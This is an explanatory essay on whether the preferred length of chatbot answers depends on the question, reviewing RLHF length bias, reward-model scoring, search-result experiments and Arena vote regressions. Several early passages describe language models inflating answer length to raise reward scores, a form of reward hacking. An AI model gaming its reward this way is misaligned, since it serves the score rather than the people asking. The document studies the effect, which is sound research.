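# Does the preferred length of an AI answer depend on the question?

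## The claim, and how answer length enters preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for turning a language model, which by itself only continues text, into an assistant whose answers people like. First, a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make a preference pair. Developers use thousands of these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the score. They then adjust the language model until its answers score high. This last stage uses the score in place of human judgments, so the assistant learns any errors in how the score measures what people like.

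One of the best documented mistakes concerns length. People who compare answers pick the longer one somewhat more often than not, reward models trained on their choices score long answers higher, and language models trained on those scores become wordy. The obvious fix is to remove the effect of length on the score, but Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that this also discards a real preference, because people have good reason to want longer answers to some queries. They think how much length should count depends on the question.

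### From a choice to a score

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons as preference data for an OpenAI system that searched the web and wrote paragraph-length answers. Contractors read both answers and their references, spending about ten minutes on each comparison. They then gave an overall verdict that one answer was better or that the two were equally good, and only that verdict was used in training.

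To get from verdicts to scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons and which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still gives as the standard formulation. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A chosen) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

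If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. With equal scores the prediction is 50%, and with a difference of 2 it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

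The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic or difficulty, adds the same amount to both scores and therefore cannot affect the predicted choice. The prompt can matter only by changing how much some feature of the *answers* counts. The length weight is how much a difference in length changes the probability of being chosen, with other measured features held fixed. "It depends on the question" is therefore a claim about how the length weight, or something more complicated than a weight, varies from prompt to prompt.

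### How length becomes a shortcut

The tilt towards longer answers in the data is fairly small. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer answer was preferred in three datasets. It was preferred 55.7% of the time in the WebGPT comparisons, 59.6% in a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes stood in for choices, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of dialogues with machine-made preferences. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would fit the WebGPT figure by giving the longer answer a bonus of about 0.23, the difference in scores that corresponds to 55.7%. That is a weak signal, and a model with access to everything else in the answers ought to be able to keep the bonus for length small.

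Reward models trained on preference data can turn a weak preference for length into a strong one. When Singhal and colleagues took sets of eight answers to the same prompt and compared each answer's reward score with its length, the average correlation was 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. They also followed individual pairs through training and found that the model never became confident on most of them. The pairs on which it did become confident were largely ones where the longer answer was preferred, and when it was confidently wrong, it was usually because the shorter answer was preferred. Accuracy, support and relevance are hard to judge from text, so a model that cannot learn them well relies on length, which is easy to detect and predicts the preferred answer slightly more than half the time. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the human choice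 on only 61.5% of pairs, not far above the rate from always choosing the longer answer.

The language model then trains to raise these scores. Unlike a person choosing between two given answers, the model can change how long its answers are, so if longer answers score higher on nearly every prompt, it can raise its score on nearly every prompt by writing more. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) to 230. They sorted answers into narrow bands of length and measured how much the score rose within each band, where length could not explain the gain. These gains made up 2% of the total improvement on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

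Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, using a fixed target for each dataset. On WebGPT, the resulting model won 56% of comparisons against the untrained starting point, while the model trained on the real reward model won 58%. This near-tie is good evidence that the learned scores contained little information beyond length. It is weaker evidence about human readers than it looks, because the judges were language models simulating human raters, and they warn that such judges may favour length themselves.

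*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of training that made an answer longer than the question called for. A user asks the assistant to use "a stitch in time saves nine" in a sentence. Before reinforcement learning, the model writes one sentence, about a brother who never puts off repairs. Afterwards, it writes a longer reply about car maintenance, with the proverb added as a second sentence. Shen and colleagues present this as a decline, and the request supports that judgment because it asked for one sentence.

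*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which answers also grew longer when graders used checklists instead of preference pairs, so human choices are not the only cause of longer answers. In that work, checklist items that require something to be *present* carried 90.2% of the weight, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy them.

### When a taste for length is a bias

Still, not every preference for length is an error. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, define length bias as a systematic tendency to favour longer responses "by conflating verbosity with quality". A longer answer may contain a step that the shorter one leaves out, and a reader who picks it for that step is not conflating the two. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, where they call length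 only a surface factor that matters mainly because longer answers tend to carry more information.

A positive length weight in human choices could mean that people like the extra content or that length itself impresses them. Length bias is the tendency to score longer answers higher than their content warrants. A reward model can have this bias even if the people who supplied its data did not, because it may have learned to treat length as a sign of thoroughness and then applied that to answers that are merely long. People also don't always choose the answer that would serve them best. A rater who skims may reward an answer that a reader with a problem to solve would find tiresome.

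### The claim and its two examples

Bu and colleagues report that existing corrections for length bias weakened the link between length and score, but the corrected reward models agreed less well with human choices. They attribute the lower agreement to the corrections treating length the same way for every query. They divide queries into two kinds. On a length-sensitive query, such as "Explain to me like I'm five", users want a longer, more detailed answer. On a length-neutral query, such as "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?", users want a direct answer. They propose a reward model in which the prompt determines how much length counts.

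The general claim that the preferred length depends on the question is hard to dispute. Hardly anyone wants as many words for naming a capital city as for explaining how vaccines work. The examples given for the claim are less convincing.

"Explain to me like I'm five" is an instruction about how to answer and has no topic. Taken literally, it is a request for a simple answer, which could well be short. It is also, nearly word for word, the name of a Reddit forum. Bu and colleagues ran their main experiments on the WebGPT comparisons, 98% of which Nakano and colleagues took from that forum. Nakano and colleagues also put "Explain:" in front of posts that were not phrased as questions, reasoning that the forum's name is sometimes an implicit part of the question. If the phrase marks a query as needing a long answer, then almost the whole dataset needs long answers, yet the shorter answer won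 in roughly 44% of the pairs.

Under the WebGPT instructions, raters were to weigh, in descending order of importance, whether an answer contained unsupported claims, whether it answered the core question, whether it offered additional helpful information (which "does not necessarily need to answer the question directly"), how coherent it was, and how much irrelevant material it contained. Because additional helpful information ranks above irrelevant material, a rater who followed the list would lean towards the fuller answer on any query. Nakano and colleagues also say that people go to the forum for original, simplified explanations, and that they did not want raters to apply these criteria. The comparisons record the judgements of trained contractors following a particular brief, and those judgements may not reflect what the person asking wanted.

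The garlic question has a different problem, which is that it asks for a cause, while a factual lookup asks for a specific fact that a word, number or sentence can supply. Bu and colleagues call the question specific and say that users want a to-the-point answer. It does have a one-word answer, allicin, which Science News' *Decoding Garlic's Pizzazz* identifies as the source of raw garlic's prickly taste. But the question also asks about things like garlic. The Bangor Daily News (2011), drawing on a researcher who studies chemical irritants, lists ginger, cinnamon, horseradish and wasabi as other sources of heat, and names a different compound, gingerol, for ginger. It adds that the effect has less to do with taste than with feeling, because pungent compounds activate pain receptors. Someone who wants to know how that works also needs the explanation in Science News, that certain receptors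 respond both to particular molecules and to unpleasant temperatures, and let calcium ions flood into nerve cells, which then fire.

The garlic question therefore has a one-word answer, a two-sentence answer and a paragraph-long answer, none of them padded. "Allicin" would satisfy someone filling in a crossword but explain little to a curious cook. The question's wording probably favours the two-sentence answer, but doesn't settle the matter. "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" would have been a clearer example, because nearly everything after the number is surplus. The weakness of the garlic example doesn't refute the claim, but it suggests that sorting queries by eye into those that need long answers and those that don't is harder than the two labels imply.

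### An older version of the idea

The philosopher H. P. Grice stated the underlying principle in 1975, in a theory of how conversation works. He held that people who talk cooperatively contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. One of the maxims he placed under this principle, the maxim of quantity, has two parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry gives them as making your contribution as informative as is required and making it no more informative than that.

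Grice's maxim of quantity concerns how much information an answer gives, while brevity falls under a separate maxim, manner. An answer can therefore fail by telling the reader more than she needs or by using too many words to tell her the right amount, and a word count does not distinguish the two failures. How much she needs depends on the purpose of the exchange, which the wording of her question may not reveal. In one of Grice's cases, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, someone planning a holiday in France and hoping to visit a friend asks where the friend lives, and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". That is too little for planning a route, but it would be enough in small talk. If this is right, a model that reads only the prompt can at best estimate the appropriate length for a typical asker.

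Grice's maxim is a norm for speakers, of course. It does not predict which of two answers a paid rater will pick.

### Three things "it depends" could mean

The claim that preferred length depends on the question covers at least three hypotheses, each with different consequences for how a reward model should work.

Under the *varying weight* hypothesis, people prefer longer answers to every query, other things equal, but by different amounts. Extra length helps a lot for a request for an explanation and hardly at all for a factual lookup. Under the *changing sign* hypothesis, the length weight is positive for some queries and negative for others. Where it is negative, people tend to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equally good answers. Under the *ideal length* hypothesis, each query has a length at which people like the answer best, and they like it less the further it is from that length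 in either direction, so no single weight describes the query.

Let L be the length of an answer in hundreds of words and q the query. The first two hypotheses add a term w(q) × L to the score, and differ in whether w(q) can be negative. The third subtracts a penalty such as c × (L − L*(q))², where L*(q) is the ideal length and c sets how quickly the score drops as the length moves away from it. Each cell in the table gives the chance that people choose the longer of two equally good answers, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula from numbers invented for illustration.

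| Hypothesis | Explanation, 50 v. 150 words | Explanation, 150 v. 300 words | Pointed question, 50 v. 150 words | Pointed question, 150 v. 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying weight (0.8 and 0.1) | 69% | 77% | 52% | 54% |
| Changing sign (0.8 and −0.4) | 69% | 77% | 40% | 35% |
| Ideal length (300 and 150 words, c = 0.5) | 88% | 75% | 62% | 25% |

All three hypotheses predict that the longer answer will win on the explanation request, so data from such requests will do little to distinguish them. Their predictions differ on the pointed question.

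Counting how often longer and shorter answers won cannot show whether the preferred length depends on the query. Even if the query did not matter and the longer answer won 55.7% of the time on every query, the shorter answer would still win the remaining 44.3%. Sorting the pairs by outcome would then produce two large groups whose questions did not differ. Many shorter answers win because of chance and disagreement between raters, whatever the query. WebGPT's raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Differences in quality add to these wins, since a longer answer may lose because it contains a mistake.

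To show that length preference depends on the query, a researcher has to group the queries *before* looking at the votes, by their wording or by what the askers said they wanted, and then estimate the length weight within each group while holding quality as equal as possible. Positive weights of different sizes in two groups would favour the varying weight hypothesis. A weight reliably below zero in one group would count against it, but it wouldn't show whether the weight is always negative for those queries or was negative only because all the answers were too long.

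Settling that last question takes at least three lengths per query. If people like 150 words best and the experiment offers them only 50 and 250, both answers are equally far from the ideal and people will choose each about half the time, which an analyst could easily read as proof that length is irrelevant. The range of lengths also matters. Answers in the WebGPT data average 169 tokens, perhaps 125 words. If the ideal for most of those questions is 300 words, nearly every comparison is between answers that are too short, and the data will show a steady preference for longer answers that would reverse once answers grew past the ideal.

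Bu and colleagues do not choose between the hypotheses. Their epigraph, from Confucius, is "Excess and deficiency are equally at fault", which expresses the ideal length view. They describe users who favour conciseness on specific queries, which could mean either that the preference for length changes sign or that the ideal length is short for those queries. Their reward model multiplies a length score by a factor computed from the prompt, which is closest in form to the first two hypotheses.

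### What "length-neutral" means

The label "length-neutral" is also confusing because its meaning varies. In ordinary English, being neutral about length means not caring about it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses the term in this sense when it says that its target for reward models is "not global length neutrality", meaning a state in which length has no effect on scores anywhere. Its aim is narrower, that length alone should not lift a wrong answer above a right one. But Bu and colleagues introduce length-neutral queries as those on which users *prefer* a direct answer, which is a preference about length, or close to one. In their data, the term instead covers any pair in which the chosen answer was the shorter one.

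A reward model should behave differently under each of these senses. Where length does not matter, the longer of two equally good answers wins half the time, and a score that ignores length is correct. But the score should fall as the answer gets longer if people prefer shorter answers. In a set of pairs selected because the shorter answer won, the longer one never wins, whatever the questions were. A rule that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair in that set right and every pair in the matching "length-sensitive" set wrong.

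The label is also easily applied to the prompt instead of the pair. *Reward Bias Substitution*, summarising Bu and colleagues, refers to "length-sensitive prompts, where annotators favor the longer response", as if the result of one comparison showed a lasting property of the question. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) also splits pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer was preferred, but only to measure an AI judge's length bias. It compares the judge's accuracy on the two groups and takes the gap as the measure of bias, which requires no assumption about the questions.

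## Experiments in which people judged short and long answers

Experimenters can group the queries before anyone judges the answers, and can set the lengths of the answers themselves. The experiment that comes closest to testing Bu and colleagues' claim in this way predates chatbots and concerns search engines. Kaisser, Hearst and Lowe (2008), in *Improving Search Results Quality by Customizing Summary Lengths*, asked how much text a search engine should show under each result. The standard then was one or two lines. One group of people predicted how long the best answer to each query would be, and another group then rated answers of five different lengths.

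### Predicting the right length from the query

The predictions covered 12,790 queries from the database of Powerset, a search company. Many were full questions or fragments of questions, such as "date of next US election". The queries averaged 5.8 words, about twice the length of a typical web query at the time, which makes them more like chatbot prompts than most search queries are. For each query, three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, chose the most suitable type of result from 17 options, among them a person, a number, advice, an explanation and general information on a topic. They also chose the best length: a word or short phrase, a sentence, one or more paragraphs, an article, a list, or something else.

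The lengths that judges predicted varied a great deal with the type of result. They expected short answers to precise queries, such as those asking for a number, and longer ones to requests for advice or general information. Less predictably, judges most often chose a list as the length for queries about organisations ("around the world travel agency"), which often had several right answers, whereas queries about people ("CEO of microsoft") usually had one. Kaisser and colleagues conclude that the type of result is related to the length but does not determine it.

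The judges often disagreed about individual queries. All three chose the same length for 18.5% of queries, two of the three agreed for 56.4%, and all three chose different lengths for 25.2%. Two judges of the same query had about a 37% chance of choosing the same length, compared with a 51% chance of choosing the same type of result. If three people chose at random among six lengths, they would all agree on about 3% of queries. The judges did better than chance, but by less than this comparison suggests, because some lengths were far more popular than others.

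A reward model that uses the prompt to decide how much length should count could at best learn the average of these opinions, though that average may still be useful. Some of the disagreement is also mild, because two judges who chose "one or more paragraphs" and "an article" count as disagreeing as much as two who chose a phrase and an article.

### One answer at five lengths

For the ratings, Kaisser and colleagues started from the 1,099 queries (9% of the total) on which all three judges had agreed about both type and length. They took a random subset and removed queries that Wikipedia obviously could not answer, such as requests for song lyrics, which left 170. Workers found suitable Wikipedia passages for 146 of these and marked out a section, paragraph, sentence and phrase in each. The phrases averaged 38 characters, the sentences 148, the paragraphs 491 and the sections 1,574, or very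 roughly 6, 25, 80 and 260 words. The fifth and longest version was the whole article, which judges opened through a link.

One query asked who first climbed K2. The phrase answer was "Lino Lacedelli and Achille Compagnoni", which was enough for someone who only wanted the names. The sentence answer added that Ardito Desio had led the expedition. The paragraph answer gave the date (31 July 1954) and mentioned a Pakistani colonel on the team, an American attempt the year before on which a climber died in a storm, and Walter Bonatti, who carried oxygen to 26,600 feet for the two men. The sentence answer was awkward to read by itself because it began with "The expedition" without having introduced one, and a judge could have marked it down for that regardless of its length.

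About ten workers rated each combination of query and length from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good). Kaisser and colleagues grouped the queries by predicted length and fitted a straight line to the ratings in each group, numbering the five lengths 1 to 5. The first column of numbers in the table gives the slopes of these lines. The other two columns, calculated from those slopes, give the total change along each line and the slopes expected under the ideal length hypothesis.

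| Length that the judges had predicted | Change in rating per step | Change from phrase to whole article | Slope expected under ideal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | −0.85 | −3.4 | −0.84 |
| Sentence | −0.55 | −2.2 | −0.42 |
| One or more paragraphs | +0.33 | +1.3 | 0 to +0.42 |
| Article | +0.86 | +3.4 | +0.84 |

The preferred length clearly depended on the query here. The fitted rating fell by 3.4 points from the phrase to the article on queries where the judges had predicted a phrase, and rose by the same amount where they had predicted an article. The slopes are between 7 and 19 times their standard errors. Those standard errors are probably too small, because some workers rated well over a hundred answers each and ratings from the same worker are not independent. Slopes this large would very likely still be distinguishable from zero after a correction.

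Two negative slopes are hard to reconcile with the varying weight hypothesis, in which longer is always better. It is harder to choose between the changing sign and ideal length hypotheses, because a straight line cannot show a peak. If the rating falls by c × (k − k\*)², where k is the answer's step and k\* is the ideal step, a straight line through the five steps has slope 2c × (k\* − 3). Setting c to 0.21 to match the phrase group gives the values in the last column, which agree fairly well with the slopes for the other three groups. This is some evidence for the ideal length hypothesis, but the changing sign hypothesis also fits because it allows any four slopes.

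The evidence for an ideal length comes from Kaisser and colleagues, who observed that judges hardly penalised an answer one step away from the predicted length and penalised answers further away in either direction more heavily. If each query does have an ideal length, that also explains how the length weight could change sign within a single dataset. The average WebGPT answer would fall between the paragraph and the section on the study's length scale, which is too long for a query best answered by a phrase and too short for one best answered by an article.

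### What the judges were rating

The instructions made an effect of length easier to find, because they told workers that the researchers were "especially interested in the length of the response" and asked whether it contained too much or not enough information. Workers who read this would mark down the K2 paragraph for its detour through the American attempt. Someone asked only which of two answers is better might enjoy the detour or not notice it. The ratings are therefore good evidence of what length people consider suitable, but weaker evidence of how much length affects a choice when nobody has mentioned it.

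Like the contractors who compared WebGPT's answers, the workers had not asked the questions themselves and were guessing what a stranger wanted. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of how preference data is produced, but weaker evidence of what would have satisfied the person who typed the query. Kaisser and colleagues spent about $170 on some 7,300 tasks, or a little over two cents each. At that rate, a worker has little reason to open an encyclopedia article and read it, so high ratings for whole articles may mean only that an article looked like the right kind of answer.

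Keeping only the unanimous queries probably exaggerated the effect. The judges disagreed on most of the 12,790 queries, and if two wanted a phrase and the third wanted a paragraph, ratings would presumably depend less on the answer's length. The selection also means that the experiment partly tested whether one group of Mechanical Turk workers shares another group's expectations, and it found that they do, at least where the first group was unanimous.

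Longer passages also contained more information, so the positive slopes could reflect a preference for more content rather than more words. This objection applies less to the negative slopes. All of the answers were correct and each longer passage included the shorter ones, so the paragraph contained everything in the phrase. If a judge still preferred the phrase, either the extra material counted against the paragraph or it made the part that mattered harder to find. Kaisser and colleagues did not compare answers that had the same content but different lengths, which would be needed to separate the effect of added words from that of added information.

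The researchers also tried to predict the appropriate length automatically. They trained a classifier on 805 queries, using only counts of the words in each query, and it chose the correct one of three length bins for 78% of 286 other queries. The two sets total 1,091, close to the number of queries on which the judges were unanimous, so the classifier was probably tested only on these easier cases. The researchers don't report how often always guessing the most common bin would have been right, so the 78% is hard to interpret. Still, the result is an early sign that a query's wording can help predict the appropriate length.

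### When a factual question gets a paragraph

An earlier experiment found that people looking up a fact tended to want more than a phrase, almost the opposite of what Kaisser and colleagues' results might suggest. In *What Makes a Good Answer?* (2003), Lin, Quan and colleagues had 32 students with a background in computer science use a question-answering system on questions such as where Devil's Tower is and what the capital of Burkina Faso is. The system drew on an encyclopedia and was always right. It showed the exact answer alone, or with the sentence, paragraph or whole document it came from.

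In a survey at the end, 53% of the students preferred the paragraph, 23% the document and 20% the sentence, while one person preferred the bare answer, according to Kaisser and colleagues' review of the experiment. Several students said the sentence added little. For instance, a sentence supporting someone's date of birth might be "he was born on March 14, 1879", which leaves out the person's name.

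Differences in layout explain much of the conflict between the two experiments. Lin and colleagues always put the exact answer at the top, and highlighted the relevant sentence in the paragraph and the document. A student asking where the ukulele came from could read "Portugal" and stop, or read on, so the paragraph added little work. In Kaisser and colleagues' experiment, the K2 names were in the second sentence of the paragraph, and nothing marked them. A chatbot answer that opens with the fact and then gives background resembles the display the students liked, even if it is as long as an answer that buries the fact.

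Lin and colleagues' other measurements suggest that the students used the paragraph to check the answer. In one part of the experiment, the students saw only the exact answer at first and could ask for more text until they were ready to accept or reject it. A label described the source as trusted, biased or of unknown authority, though the text was the same in each case. On average, students stopped before reaching a full paragraph when the source was labelled trusted, and went on to a paragraph or more when its authority was labelled unknown. They accepted nearly 98% of answers with the trusted label and about 90% of the rest. Some said afterwards that they didn't trust the computer and wanted to check.

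In another part, the students had to complete tasks as quickly as possible. Some tasks had a single question and others had several related ones, such as Marilyn Monroe's real name, birthplace and dates. On the tasks with several questions, students who got whole documents typed less than half as many queries as students who got bare answers, because the surrounding text already answered the next question. They didn't finish significantly faster, though, so reading the extra text seems to have taken up the time they saved on typing.

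People preferred a paragraph to both shorter and longer displays, which fits the ideal length hypothesis. This result cannot show that the ideal length depends on the question, because all the questions were factual lookups. But people wanted different amounts of text for questions of the same kind, depending on how much they trusted the source and what else they needed to find out. The wording of a question like "When was Marilyn Monroe born?" doesn't indicate either of these.

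### Text that helps and text that gets in the way

People can also like a length that slows them down, or dislike one that helps. In the eye-tracking study *What are you looking for?*, Cutrell and Guan (2007) measured how well 22 participants performed search tasks when the snippet, the short extract under each search result, was one line, two to three lines, or six to seven lines long. Six of the tasks were informational, such as finding out when and from which port the Titanic sailed. The other six were navigational, where the goal was to reach a particular website, such as the 2006 World Cup home page.

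According to Kaisser and colleagues' summary, participants were 24 seconds faster on average with the longest snippets on informational tasks, and 10 seconds slower with them on navigational ones. The eye-tracking data suggest that the longer snippets drew people's eyes away from the web address, which they needed for navigational tasks. This is the changing sign pattern, but in time rather than preference, which Cutrell and Guan did not report. An ideal length of one line for navigational tasks would also produce this result. Chatbot users are not usually looking for a web address below the answer, so the slowdown may not carry over, but surrounding text could still make the fact harder to find on a factual lookup.

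Rose, Orr and Kantamneni (2007), in *Summary Attributes and Perceived Search Quality*, found much less effect of length. They showed users of Yahoo's search engine summaries of two, three or four lines, which editors had written to differ only in length. About 1,000 people answered each survey question in each condition. Length had no significant effect on how good people thought the results were. The only difference concerned clutter, where the two-line version did best. Even that could be due to chance, since the survey had twelve questions. If length had no effect and the answers were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one difference passing the usual 95% threshold.

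The large number of participants makes this null result fairly convincing, but it covers only a narrow range of lengths. Going from two lines to four doubles the text, whereas each step between Kaisser and colleagues' passages at least tripled it. Kaisser and colleagues found that being one step away from the ideal length made little difference, so a survey covering less than one step should find almost no effect. Rose and colleagues also used only informational searches, so we cannot tell from their data whether the effect of length varies with the query.

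Marti Hearst, one of Kaisser's co-authors, reviewed these experiments a year later in *Presentation of Search Results* (Hearst, 2009). She concluded that a paragraph may be better than a short snippet for exploratory queries, if it isn't too long. She also describes a 2004 experiment by Paek and colleagues in which 18 people could expand a snippet when they wanted more. Everyone preferred one of the expandable versions to the standard list, and a version that opened on a click made people faster and more accurate on average. Letting readers choose the length avoids having to guess it from the query, but a reward model that scores a finished answer can't give them that choice.

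### Chatbot answers

There is less evidence about chatbots themselves than some recent papers suggest. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for unnecessary length, states that users often prefer short answers for simple tasks, citing a 2024 paper by Juneja and colleagues. It later cites the same paper for the finding that people prefer simple explanations for simple events. These are different claims, because a simple explanation can be long.

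*Towards Self-Contained Answers* (Sekulić, Balog and Crestani, 2024) tested this more directly. Crowd workers read a question and chose which of three versions of a conversational assistant's answer they would rather receive: the original, the original with definitions of key terms inserted, or the original followed by an offer to explain those terms. One question was why the ketogenic diet was originally developed, and the original answer was that a doctor had tried it on epilepsy patients in 1921. The version with definitions explained that epilepsy is a neurological disease causing seizures, which might help some readers, but it also defined a treatment as an "attempted medical remediation of a health problem", which is unlikely to be useful.

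The version with definitions got 250 votes, the original 222 and the version with an offer 149. The two rewrites together got 399 votes, fewer than the 414 expected if people had chosen at random, though Sekulić and colleagues take the result as a clear preference for rewritten answers. If people had no preference between the original and the version with definitions, a gap of 28 votes or more would still occur about one time in five. The lead came entirely from answers with three definitions, where the longer version won 83 to 55. Across answers with one or two definitions, each version got 167 votes. If people had tired of the added length, answers with three definitions should have done worse than those with one.

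The workers' reasons help explain the near-tie, because they wanted different things from the same answers. In a sample of 100 of their reasons, 28% praised the better explanation, another 28% praised conciseness, and 15% liked avoiding clutter. Sekulić and colleagues did not break the votes down by type of question, so the experiment doesn't support any of the three hypotheses over the others. It does suggest that averaging over readers can make length look unimportant even when many of them care about it.

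*How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) tested an assistant on the workplace chat service Slack, comparing a version that answered directly with versions that first asked three, five or seven follow-up questions. This is weak evidence about preferred answer length because the versions differed in how long people had to wait and how much they had to type before getting an answer, and someone who resents seven questions may still want a long reply.

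Chatbot answers also differ from those in the search experiments because they can be wrong. Kaisser and colleagues and Lin and colleagues made sure that every answer was correct, so additional text carried no risk of error. A longer chatbot answer usually makes more claims, and readers may not catch the false ones. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) planted errors in some responses and left viewpoints out of others. Crowd workers failed to recognise the factual errors but found it easier to spot missing viewpoints, and their satisfaction depended mostly on the diversity of the response. The study did not vary length, but if raters notice omissions more readily than errors, they will tend to credit a longer answer for its coverage without penalising it for its mistakes.

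In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 participants tried two AI health assistants, one of which tended to give longer answers. They were more likely to report scanning the longer answers for relevant information, whereas people in another part of the study, where answers were shorter, more often read them in full. When asked about length, participants still tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. Six of them preferred the assistant with shorter answers, three preferred the one with longer answers and one had no preference. The assistants also asked clarifying questions differently, so this split may have little to do with length.

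## Votes on chat platforms, by type of request

On public voting platforms, the person who judges the answers also typed the prompt and presumably wanted an answer, unlike most of the judges in these experiments. The best known platform is Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS started in 2023 and a company, LMArena, now owns. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. LMArena uses these votes to rank the models.

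Nobody sets the lengths of answers on chat platforms, so analysts rely on the differences in length that the models happen to produce. They have far more votes than any of the experiments, and they use a regression to separate the effect of an answer's length from that of the model's general quality.

### How analysts estimate a length weight

The usual method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post of August 2024 about models whose rank seemed to owe something to long, heavily formatted answers. The ranking already used the Bradley–Terry model, with one strength s for each language model in place of a score for each answer. LMSYS added the difference in length, d, as a further term:

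P(A wins) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ × d)

Fitting the formula to the votes gives the strengths and the length weight γ together.

To calculate d, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, then normalised the result. Before normalisation, a 20-token gap gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. An answer twice as long as the other always gets 0.33 at this stage. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which applied a similar regression to a French platform, describes the normalisation as standardising, which makes one unit of d one standard deviation.

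On that reading, LMSYS's weight of 0.267 for length means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 57% of the time. When the regression also counted headers, bold text and lists, the weight for length was 0.249, and none of the other three weights was above 0.031. Lists had a weight of 0.111 when the regression left out length, so most of the apparent preference for lists went along with a preference for longer answers.

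The analysis was meant to correct the ranking, and it moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. LMSYS cautioned that the analysis was observational and that other factors, such as a worked explanation of a reasoning problem, could make an answer both longer and better.

### Factual lookups in Search Arena

A single length weight for all prompts can't show whether the preference for length depends on the question, but *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated the weight separately for different types of request. The votes came from a Chatbot Arena tab, also called Search Arena, where both models could search the web and cite what they found. The tab collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes between 18 March and 8 May 2025.

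Three of the researchers read 100 prompts and drew up nine categories of intent, including factual lookup, explanation, analysis, recommendation and creative generation. GPT-4.1 then labelled the remaining prompts based on the user's query. This sorting did not use the votes, whereas Bu and colleagues sorted their pairs by which answer won.

The category labels are fairly reliable but imperfect. GPT-4.1's labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but that figure allows for a second choice of category. The human annotators agreed with one another at only 0.65 on the primary label. Mislabelled prompts would tend to make the categories look more alike than they are.

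Factual lookups, such as "Who invented lambda calculus?", made up 19.3% of prompts. The length weight was 0.334 over all prompts and 0.156 on lookups. If one unit is one standard deviation, as the method implies, an answer that much longer wins about 58% of the time overall and 54% on lookups. The weight was statistically significant in every intent category and smallest for lookups.

Miroyan and colleagues take this to suggest that users prefer less verbose answers to lookups than to other queries. The weight on lookups is still positive, so the longer answer tended to win there too, only by less. Of the three hypotheses, this result most directly supports varying weight. It does not support a change of sign, at least between categories this broad.

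A rough calculation suggests that the difference is more than noise. If people voted on lookups as often as on other prompts, about 2,400 votes concerned lookups. When contests are close, the standard error of a weight on a standardised feature is about 2/√n, which gives 0.04, or 0.05 if a third of the votes were ties and were dropped. The lookup weight would then lie between 0.06 and 0.25. For the overall weight to be 0.334, the weight on the other prompts must be near 0.38, about four standard errors above the lookup weight. The gap is probably fewer standard errors than that, because repeat voters and the need to estimate the models' strengths at the same time both add uncertainty.

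The exact values are less reliable than the direction. LMArena found a length weight of 0.255 in an earlier analysis of about 7,000 Search Arena votes from the platform's first four weeks. The rise from 0.255 to 0.334 is nearly half as large as the gap between lookups and the full set. The length weight therefore depends on which models are competing and what they write, as well as on what users want.

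### Why didn't short answers win?

The positive weight on length for lookups is surprising because, in Kaisser and colleagues' experiment, ratings fell steadily as answers grew longer on queries that called for a phrase. Search Arena's answers to lookups averaged 168 words, between the paragraph and the section on the experiment's scale, so longer answers should have received fewer votes.

Unlike Search Arena's voters, Kaisser and colleagues' judges were told to consider length. Search Arena's lookup prompts also averaged about 17 words, three times as long as the search queries in the earlier experiment, so many of them probably asked for more than a name or a date. The lookup category covers "specific information" as well as single facts.

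The answers could also be wrong, or the search could fail. A model that finds nothing useful may say so in two sentences and lose to a longer answer that contains the fact. The regression cannot separate this effect from a preference for length. Lin and colleagues' students could rely on every answer being right, but still wanted a paragraph so that they could check the answer. People reading a chatbot's account of recent events have more reason to want one, since the account may be wrong.

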